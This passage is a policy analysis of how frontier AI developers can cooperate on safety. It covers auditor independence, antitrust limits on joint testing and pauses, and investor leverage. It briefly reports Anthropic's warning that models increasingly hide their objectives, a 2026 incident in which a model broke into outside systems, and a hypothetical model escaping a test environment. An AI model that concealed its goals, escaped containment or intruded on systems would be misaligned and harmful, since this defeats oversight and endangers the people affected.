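- **A regulator stood behind the audits.** Gujarat's could penalise or close a plant, which gave an honest report consequences.

Even so, a joint body could copy much of the system. It would keep a list of qualified auditors, choose at random from those with the right expertise, pay them from the general levy and have a second team repeat perhaps one audit in five. If all audits cost the same, the repeats would add about 20% to auditing costs. Terms of two or three years would make more sense than annual ones, because each new auditor has to spend time learning how a company works.

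Under the accord, by contrast, each company must hire its own auditor by 31 December. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors in such arrangements disclose their financial ties, use standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Several of Brundage's colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more auditing, but these proposals would restrict their own employers.

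The word "audit" also covers very different amounts of scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice. A company could therefore meet the accord's deadline with an audit that misses what the company chose to hide.

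The auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit modelled on the accounting board, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that an independent private market for this work does not exist yet, so the government should do the testing first and gradually hand it over to private firms it has approved. That arrangement would be more independent, but CAISI would need far more money and staff, and its leadership changed in July. If the planned authority accredits auditors in the meantime, the audited companies will control who may audit them unless the independent directors alone make those decisions.

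Even if the body paid auditors centrally, developers could still influence them by controlling access. An auditor who can see only the systems a company chooses to show has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Members would therefore need to agree in advance which records, models and staff every auditor can access, and let the body, rather than the developer, decide whether an auditor has asked for too much.

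## Staying within competition law

Developers that meet to discuss safety are still competitors, so the law that bans price fixing applies to their meetings too. In the United States the main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, whose first section bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Most joint safety work probably complies, but an agreement to hold back products may not. Cautious lawyers sometimes advise against projects that courts would allow.

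### The two US tests

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, or automatically illegal. If rivals agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, a judge will not normally ask whether they had a good reason. Such agreements so rarely help customers that courts presume they are harmful.

For most other agreements, courts use the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially reduces competition. The companies can reply that it also improves competition, perhaps by creating something none of them would have built alone. They can still lose if a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same thing. A shared test network should do well under this rule, because its members still compete on price and quality, and customers get safety results they can compare.

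Both tests require an agreement, so a developer that delays a model on its own, as Anthropic did in November 2026, does not break this rule. A rival that sees the announcement and independently decides to wait is probably safe too. Conditional offers are riskier. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses an essay in which Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) once accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of inviting collusion by telling investors that it would end a price war if its rival did. Valassis settled in 2006, so no court ruled on the point, and calling for a public debate about safety is very different from offering to raise prices. Still, such an essay carries enough risk that a developer's lawyers would want to review it before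 publication.

The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general, customers and competitors can all sue over the same agreement. Only the Justice Department can bring federal criminal charges. Customers and competitors who win recover three times their losses. If a court found that an agreement had cost customers $200 million, the members would owe $600 million, and the customers could collect all of it from any one member. A small developer therefore takes on some of its larger partners' legal risk when it joins a consortium.

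### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

| Kind of cooperation | Likely US test | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing tests and facilities | Rule of reason | Access that reveals a rival's commercial plans |
| Exchanging information | Rule of reason | Details of prices, customers, costs or release dates |
| Setting common standards | Rule of reason | Requirements that shut out competitors without making anyone safer |
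| Agreeing to delay or withhold a model | Possibly automatic illegality | Binding promises between rivals, with penalties for breaking them |

Felstead thinks that testing one another's models, sharing incident reports and jointly building models for safety research are unlikely to cause serious legal trouble. He identifies four dangers, two of them fairly easy to recognise. Developers would be fixing prices if they agreed on a minimum price for their safest models, even if they meant to spend the extra money on safety research. They would be dividing the market if one agreed to serve only businesses and another only consumers. Even an informal understanding could count, so a joint body that assigns research topics to its members should state that the assignments do not limit what anyone may sell.

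Avoiding the exchange of sensitive information is harder, because safety teams need technical detail. Learning how a rival fixed a jailbreak does little harm to competition, but learning when the rival will release the fixed model could help a company decide how hard to compete that month. Access to an unreleased model may reveal both the fix and the release date. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that worry about regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in 2025.

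Felstead's last danger, limiting output, is the most serious for a safety agreement. The legal risk differs among the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme:

- If developers respond only to public pressure, each makes its own decision. There is no agreement, so there is little risk.
- If developers sign a contract with one another to pause, a court could treat it as an automatically illegal limit on output.
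- If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and applies objective tests. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
- If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it are not conspiring.

A pause is most likely to hold if developers make firm promises, notify one another, allow inspections and punish anyone who cheats. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. OpenAI's charter raises a similar issue, because OpenAI could stop competing with a safety-conscious rival on its own but could hardly start assisting that rival without an agreement between them.

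Companies can also use common standards to exclude competitors, as steel-pipe makers did in the 1980s. A private association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring in its model safety code. Steel-pipe makers, who said they were worried about toxic fumes in fires, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, and won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give the leading steel-pipe maker immunity from the antitrust claim, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law. AI developers could similarly write a safety standard that no open-weight model could meet, whatever its risk.

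### Whether safety can justify a restraint

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to compete on price when seeking work. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for customers, so the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession.

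An agreed pause would face the same objection, since its supporters argue that competition makes AI development dangerous. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought anything from the developers. Courts have also been more lenient where a product can't exist unless companies cooperate, as when sports teams need common rules to play one another. That comparison supports the case for a joint testing body more than the case for a pause, because developers can build and sell models without agreeing on when to stop.

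Members should therefore be able to explain how their work helps competition as well as how it reduces danger. A shared safety test lets customers compare models, which may lead developers to compete harder on safety. A joint pause has no equally obvious benefit for competition.

### Existing protections and their gaps

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Congress passed it in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. Under the act, courts must apply the rule of reason to companies carrying out a joint venture under a contract. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, they owe only actual damages if they lose. In the earlier example, that would reduce the bill from $600 million to $200 million. A company that wins may recover its legal fees, which discourages weak lawsuits.

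The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research data, so it suits joint safety testing. It does not cover exchanges of price and cost information that the research does not need, or agreements to divide markets or restrict the sale of members' own products. An agreed delay would probably fall outside it for that reason. An informal working group might also fall outside it, because it has no contract. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and follow a transparent, reviewable process.

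In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organisations that develop standards. To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests, decisions by consensus and an appeals process. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have to admit a much wider group to its rule-making to meet those conditions. Even then, the extension would protect the authority but not the companies taking part in it.

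In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said jointly that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, a useful precedent for members who warn each other about attacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted such exchanges from antitrust law. It might cover a report that hackers stole a model, but it would be hard to apply to a report that a model gives good advice on growing viruses. The Act expired in the autumn of 2025, and Congress revived it that November only for a short period, so members should check whether it is in force before relying on it.

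The Law Reform Institute has drafted an equivalent for AI. It would exempt companies that share information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from a frontier model, though the government could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead thinks this is a good idea. The exemption would remove most doubt about incident reports and warnings. It is less clear whether it would cover an agreement to stop work, because the draft refers to exchanging information and assistance.

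Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on their plan. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favourable letter states only its present intentions, so it could change its mind, and states and private plaintiffs could still sue. But the letter would give members some reassurance. In 2000 the department used this procedure for a similar plan, telling an electricity research institute that it did not intend to challenge an exchange of information about cyber threats. A developer might still hesitate to ask, since a refusal to answer would leave it worse off.

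The European Union exempts some research agreements automatically under a regulation that took effect in July 2023. Competitors qualify if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25% and all of them have full access to the final results. They lose the exemption if they fix prices or limit output, with a few exceptions. Above 25% an agreement can still be lawful, but its members have to show that its benefits outweigh its harms. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably exceed the limit in at least some markets. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised to invite developers to discuss how the EU could help them "pace the frontier", according to Fladgate. Those discussions may lead to new rules, but her promise did not change the exemption.

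### What replaced the withdrawn US guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* explained to American companies how the Justice Department and the FTC would judge joint projects. The guidelines included "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. One covered groups with no more than 20% of a market. Another covered research if at least three independent efforts outside the group could act as close substitutes.

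These zones would have been of limited use to AI developers. Suppose six developers were doing comparable research. Three could have pooled their work and stayed within the research zone, because three independent efforts would remain, but adding a fourth member would have removed the protection. The EU's 25% limit works similarly. Such limits make sense for ordinary research, where a group that includes everyone has no competitors, but a safety body becomes more useful as more of the industry joins.

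The two agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them out of date. According to *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (Amato, 2026), they told businesses to consult the statutes and past cases instead. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the FTC and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidance, and Ferguson said in the Justice Department's announcement that the previous administration had left millions of businesses "in the dark".

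Two free-market research groups used the inquiry to raise AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for guidance on safety and security work, and the Mercatus Center wanted more certainty about standards and safety testing. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The agencies do not appear to have issued a replacement by early December 2026, so companies must still rely on the statutes, court decisions and narrower statements such as the one on cybersecurity.

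### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

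Amodei and Lehane may disagree less than it seems. Lehane was defending conversations, which existing law largely allows. Amodei also wants developers to agree on limits to the pace of progress, which is much harder to defend legally. But he worded his request as a waiver for conversations, which would not clearly permit such limits, so it seems too narrow for his plan.

On 15 September, Ferguson gave his personal opinion that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was concerned that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies stop competing with one another, which he called "moat-digging". This is a reasonable concern about the combination, but it does not show that all joint safety work is suspect, and Ferguson's support for new guidelines suggests that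 he accepts some collaboration.

The Justice Department was more welcoming, although it did not offer an exemption. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, said in April that the division was monitoring AI companies' collaboration but was open to "creative solutions". On 17 September his successor, Stanley Woodward, said that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said that none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

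On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would permit considerably more than a waiver that covered only conversations.

Officials from the previous administration were no keener on an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, said that the law does not prohibit genuine collaboration on safety and security. Lina Khan, who preceded Ferguson as FTC chair, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* concludes from these statements that guidance is more likely than an exemption. It adds that guidance on sharing technical warnings might not settle whether developers may coordinate release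 dates or the pace of research. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also writes that developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance or review letters. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought explicit coordination did need an exemption or guidance. The Chamber quoted the experts anonymously and did not give a count, so its account shows the range of opinions but is a poor measure of how common each one is.

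A "waiver" from federal agencies would also give companies only partial protection. The agencies can promise not to sue, but only Congress can cancel the rights of states and private plaintiffs to do so. Congress has given the president something close to a waiver in Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead suggests studying Section 708 for AI. To use it, the administration would have to treat AI safety as a matter of national defence, which may be difficult while Trump dismisses safety warnings as a hoax.

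A law that slowed all developers down would avoid the antitrust problem, because they wouldn't need to agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei turned to this option in November, when he outlined legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Companies can generally lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules, even if it would hurt their competitors.

### The "cartel" charge

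The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to a few companies with similar commercial interests writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies and would be affected by the rules, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome as well as a reason to understand the danger.

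The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar argument about cost. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Anthropic can afford that, but a law requiring every developer to buy a comparable service would ruin small developers. Rules that apply only above a certain level of capability or revenue would reduce this problem.

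An agreed pause resembles a cartel in that competitors agree to supply less. Cartels typically do this to raise prices, whereas in the six-firm model restraint costs each member $50 million and outsiders gain the most. But if the delay also let members keep selling their older models at higher prices, and this earned each of them an extra $60 million, they would profit from the pause even if it made nobody safer. An observer could not then tell whether they had joined for safety or for profit.

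The charge is therefore weak against a body that tests models, publishes its criteria and leaves each company free to set its own prices and release dates. It is much stronger against a private agreement among the market leaders to slow down, particularly if they also seek rules that bind their smaller rivals. Calling both "safety cooperation" makes the difference harder to see.

### Investors acting together

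Competition law applies to shareholders and lenders even if they take no part in the research. If several fund managers jointly pressed OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models, a court could ask whether the fund managers had organised a limit on output that the developers could not lawfully have agreed between themselves.

Texas and ten other states made this kind of argument about coal in November 2024, when they sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three of the world's largest fund managers. Together, the three held large stakes in competing coal producers, including about 30% of Peabody Energy. All three had also joined an initiative that asked fund managers to support cuts in carbon emissions. The states allege that the managers used their combined influence to make the producers mine less coal, and that this raised electricity prices and the producers' profits.

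For their Sherman Act claim, the states have to show an agreement. They also rely on the Clayton Act, which governs mergers and lets them challenge share purchases that may substantially reduce competition. The Act exempts shares bought solely as an investment, but the states argue that the managers lost this exemption by trying to influence coal output. The managers deny conspiring and say that the coal companies made their own decisions. In May 2025 the Justice Department and the FTC, by then led by Ferguson, filed a statement supporting the states' legal arguments.

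On 1 August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle allowed most of the case to proceed and dismissed only some state-law claims. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the managers had conspired or reduced coal output. A settlement or later ruling may have changed the position, so a financier's lawyers should check the court record before relying on the case.

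Even an unproven case gives AI investors reason for caution. A fund manager that separately asks each developer to join a testing body takes fairly little legal risk, but managers take much more if they agree among themselves to vote against directors unless every developer delays a release. An investor with seats on two boards would also be unwise to share one company's release plans with the other. Whether common ownership reduces competition in practice is a separate empirical question.

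### How to set up the work

Companies can reduce most of these risks before the first technical meeting. Mondaq recommends a narrow purpose, limits on sensitive information and independent decisions by each company. For a joint body, a sensible sequence would be:

1. Write down the purpose. The contract should name the danger, the work that members will do about it and the date on which they will review the arrangement. Members should then notify the agencies within the 90 days. If the plan includes any limit on products or research, they should seek a review letter before they start.
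2. Appoint neutral staff. People who do not work for any member should collect reports, run meetings and keep the minutes. An antitrust lawyer should attend and be able to stop a discussion.
3. Filter the data. The staff should remove prices, costs, customers' names, training budgets and release dates before passing a report to other members. If members need only a total or an average, they should not receive each company's figure.
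4. Keep admission open. The body should publish technical criteria, accept any company that meets them and let a rejected applicant appeal to someone independent. Non-members should be able to use its safety standards.
5. Keep commercial decisions separate. Members should not discuss prices, release dates or the speed of their research without legal clearance. Each should decide alone how to respond to a test result and keep a record of its reasons.

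Suppose a member's unreleased model escapes from a test environment three weeks before its launch. The member reports the incident to the neutral staff, who tell the other members what the weakness is and how to fix it, but leave out the model's name and launch date. Every member checks its own systems, and two decide separately to postpone a release. If someone at the next meeting asks whether everyone could agree to wait until March, the lawyer should end the discussion and take the question to the Justice Department.

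## What shareholders can demand

A shareholder who presses a developer alone runs much less antitrust risk than fund managers who act together, but also has less power. A lone shareholder can attach conditions to new money, seek a board seat, vote at shareholders' meetings, use the company's mandatory disclosures, or sell. Most of these options carry little weight at the leading developers, where founders, a trust or a foundation usually control the board. These arrangements exist partly to stop investors from putting profit ahead of safety, but they also hinder investors who want more safety.

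### Conditions on new money

An investor has the most influence before investing. It could require the developer to join a joint body within 90 days, give the body's auditors access and remain a member for at least two years. Paying in instalments would help enforce this, since the investor could withhold the second payment if the developer left early. But the developer will probably refuse if other investors offer the same money without these conditions.

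Anthropic has enough money to refuse shareholders' demands for now. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it raised another $107.3 billion, including $26 billion from six companies that make chips or sell computing. Together, these sums are more than three times the $69.8 billion due within 12 months under its purchase and lease commitments. But those commitments total about $895 billion, so Anthropic may need investors again if its revenue grows more slowly than it hopes.

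OpenAI has less room to refuse investors' conditions. In early November it secured about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. It had sought at least $30 billion at a higher valuation, and may now raise up to $20 billion in that round. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public* reported that the company would burn about $25 billion in 2026 and expected no positive cash flow until 2029. An investor in the rest of the round could ask for a safety condition with some chance of getting it, although OpenAI also closed a $122 billion round in the spring and isn't desperate for money.

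### Who controls Anthropic

Before Anthropic listed its shares, investors could elect one of its seven directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), holders of voting preferred shares elected that director, ordinary shareholders elected two, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected the other four. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic had not published its agreement with investors, which may have given their director further powers.

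Anthropic's listing introduced five classes of shares, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Amazon and Google hold the non-voting Class N shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share, but 49.9% of the general vote at most |
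| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| N | Strategic partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| E | Other employees | A few special matters |

Public investors therefore cannot win an ordinary vote against the founders even if they all agree. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven founders decide how the Class F share votes. The founders lose their majority only if fewer than three of them remain at the company for 90 days in a row, and then only after another 450 days. Amazon's stake was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but Amazon cannot use it to elect a director. If Amazon sold the shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would generally become Class A shares and the buyer could vote.

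The trust looks like a more promising route for an investor who cares about safety, but its power has limits too. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can dismiss the chief executive only through the directors it elects. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors outright. It also nominates a seventh, who could break a tie, but a committee that the founders will probably control must consent. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which he considers a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

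An investor who wants Anthropic to accept stricter joint testing would therefore do better to persuade a few people than to collect votes. Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell are obvious candidates, since The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists them as members of the board's safety and risk committee.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company's conduct affects and with its stated mission. This duty protects directors who spend money on safety work, since a shareholder could not easily sue them for giving up some profit.

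Shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty if they together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. This gives safety-minded shareholders a little leverage, but winning would be hard, because directors meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a sensible person could approve it.

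### OpenAI and the large technology companies

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company after the October 2025 restructuring, a stake then worth $135 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. The OpenAI Foundation, the original non-profit, owns roughly 26% but has far more formal power, because it alone appoints the company's directors. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general, those directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and a committee of the foundation can halt a model's release.

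Investors without votes can still have influence. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The investors had no right to replace those directors, but they could threaten to withhold money, and Microsoft offered jobs to staff who resigned. The episode is evidence that investors can sometimes get their way when employees agree with them. It is a poor example of investors overruling a safety decision, because people still dispute why the board dismissed Altman.

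Founders control several of the other developers. Mark Zuckerberg has roughly 60% of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half at Alphabet, and Elon Musk kept control of SpaceX when it listed in June 2026. Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and they could not make Zuckerberg act on it. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

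Shareholder votes matter more at Microsoft and Amazon because neither has a controlling shareholder. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign the White House accord, so shareholders could ask them to sign it. Most shareholder proposals are advisory, but a large vote in favor can embarrass a board. In 2024 the investment funds of the AFL-CIO, America's main trade union federation, asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they use AI. About 38% of votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix supported the proposals.

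Shareholders in a diversified company also have to weigh AI safety against everything else they care about. An investor who dislikes Google DeepMind's testing cannot sell that part of Alphabet and keep the search engine.

### What developers tell investors about safety

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the main risks to its business and can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that:

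- its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work
- models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure
- the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe
- other developers may not adopt similar safeguards, a point that NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* picks out

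Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies stock-market listings, told CBS News that a long list of risks is not unusual (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Lawyers include some warnings mainly so that shareholders cannot complain later. David Hsu of the Wharton School took Anthropic's warnings more seriously. He called them a governance issue because the company is asking investors to fund more autonomous AI while admitting that the AI's abilities could outpace safety. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger. He found few mentions of existential risk and little sign that Anthropic would give up much for safety.

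None of this lets an investor compare one developer's safety with another's. OpenAI has filed a draft prospectus confidentially, so its full list of risks is still private. According to SmartAsset, Altman in September ruled out a listing before 2027 while the company dealt with safety concerns. The Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) reported that OpenAI had earlier said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company".

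Listed companies must also keep investors informed after the sale. They must report a cyberattack on their own systems within four business days of deciding that it is material. That rule does not clearly cover a developer's model breaking into someone else's systems, as happened in the summer of 2026.

Shareholders could ask a listed developer to state in its annual report which joint bodies it belongs to, what those bodies require and whether it has met the requirements. The statement would be more credible than a voluntary pledge because the company could be liable if it were false. Quitting a joint body would also be more embarrassing, because the company would have to explain the change in its next report.

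### Selling the shares

If enough investors sell, the share price falls and the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same money. The threat of selling is weak when other buyers are waiting. Despite warnings about catastrophe, Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that socially minded investors barely affect a company's cost of capital by selling, because others hold the shares instead. They concluded that such investors would achieve more by keeping their shares and voting. Voting is less useful at a company whose founders can outvote everyone else.

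Many of Anthropic's largest shareholders cannot sell yet. Co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% agreed to restrictions on selling that last up to 365 days, and most other existing holders agreed to restrictions of up to 180 days, with some early exceptions. Index funds, meanwhile, have to own whatever is in their index. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index would then have to buy the shares regardless of the company's safety record.

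### The common-ownership argument

Common ownership means that the same investors hold shares in competing companies. An investor in only one developer gains if that developer wins customers by releasing a risky model early. An investor in all of them gains much less, because the rivals lose those customers, and loses on every holding if the race to release models leads to an accident that damages the whole industry. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could hurt its own business through public backlash and regulation.

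In the six-firm example, restraint costs a firm $50 million and gives every firm $20 million. Let *w* be the value that a firm's managers place on a dollar gained by a rival, compared with a dollar gained by their own firm. A firm that restrains itself without any agreement then counts its own $20 million and *w* times the $100 million that its five rivals gain. Restraint is worthwhile if

20(1 + 5*w*) > 50,

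so *w* has to be more than 0.3. A firm that values its rivals' gains at more than 30% of its own will restrain itself unprompted. At *w* = 1 it would count a net gain of $70 million.

If the firm's owners hold shares in only *m* of the five rivals, the condition becomes 20(1 + *mw*) > 50, or *w* > 1.5/*m*.

| Rivals that the owners also hold | *w* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
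| 5 | 0.3 |

Holding one rival is not enough unless the investor cares more about that rival than about the firm itself. This matters because the best evidence of overlap covers only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* identified about 90 venture capital firms and other money managers that had invested in both, using the PitchBook database in 2026. They made up about 42% of OpenAI's investors and roughly a third of Anthropic's, and included Sequoia Capital, Greylock and Founders Fund. The true number may be higher because the data omitted some investments, including Amazon's stake in OpenAI.

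Experts told WIRED that this much overlap was unusual or even unprecedented. Venture capital firms have traditionally backed one company in each market, partly because companies share secrets with their investors. Tom Nicholas, a historian of venture capital at Harvard, inferred that few investors expect a single winner or know who it would be. Investors seem to hold stakes in both companies to protect their returns, so the overlap is not evidence that they want either one to slow down.

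WIRED counted investors but didn't measure their stakes, many of which may be too small to matter. Suppose a fund owns 0.2% of each of the six firms. If one firm restrains itself, the fund's share of the $70 million net gain is $140,000, which might not pay for the lawyers and staff needed to campaign for that restraint. Investors can also free ride on one another's campaigning.

Small stakes also bring few votes. Economists often estimate *w* by weighting each investor's interests by its control over the firm. If an investor has a share γ of the firm's votes, a share *a* of its profits and a share *b* of a rival's profits, then *w* is the sum of γ*b* over all investors divided by the sum of γ*a*. Suppose a diversified fund owns 30% of every firm, and a founder owns the other 70% of this firm and nothing else. Then *w* = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 0.16, which is below the threshold. The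 fund would need a stake of about 40% to pass it.

If thousands of small shareholders held that 70% instead, *w* would be close to 1, because none would have noticeable control. Founder control therefore greatly weakens the argument. The formula may even overstate the fund's influence, since a founder with a majority can ignore it. Anthropic's co-founders each had shares worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, based on the holdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any financial interest they have in rivals is presumably tiny by comparison. They might still restrain the company because of its mission or their own beliefs, but not because of common ownership.

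The argument is stronger for index funds and pension funds. Since SpaceX and Anthropic listed in 2026, these funds have been able to own part of almost every leading American developer, with an indirect interest in OpenAI through Microsoft. They also own the banks, hospitals and other companies that a rogue model might harm, so they would bear some of the victims' losses. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) likewise argues that people can bear the risks of an AI downturn without owning AI stocks. But broad owners also gain more from faster AI, and those who expect the gains to outweigh the danger may prefer no delay.

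### Evidence from airlines

Economists disagree about whether common owners change what companies do, and they have argued most about airline fares. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu studied fares on American routes from 2001 to 2014, when the same large fund managers owned shares in most of the big airlines. They used the estimate of *w* described above to adjust a standard index of market concentration, which runs from 0 to 10,000. Common ownership added more than 2,000 points on the average route, about ten times the increase then presumed harmful under US merger guidelines.

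The study then compared each route with itself over time and found that fares rose when common ownership of the airlines serving it increased. It estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. Owners might have bought airline shares because they expected fares to rise, so the study also used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors. That deal changed who owned the airlines for reasons that had little to do with particular routes, and the link between common ownership and fares remained.

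Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). They pointed out that the adjusted index combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of passengers. When they separated the two, the link with fares came from market shares, not ownership or control. Market shares and fares can move together for many reasons, such as a change in demand on a route. The original result also depended on an assumption about how much control shareholders keep while an airline is bankrupt. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu rejected the criticism.

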